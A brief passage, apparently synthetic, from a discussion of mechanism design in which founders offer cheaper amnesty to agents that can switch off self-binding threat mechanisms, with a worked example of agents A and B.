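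If the founders announce in advance that amnesty will cost less for agents that can switch off their mechanisms, a threatener that binds itself during the window has a reason to include a release clause. If A can stop its mechanism, it only has to return the 40. Otherwise, it also has to pay for B's protection and risks the full fine if anything goes wrong.
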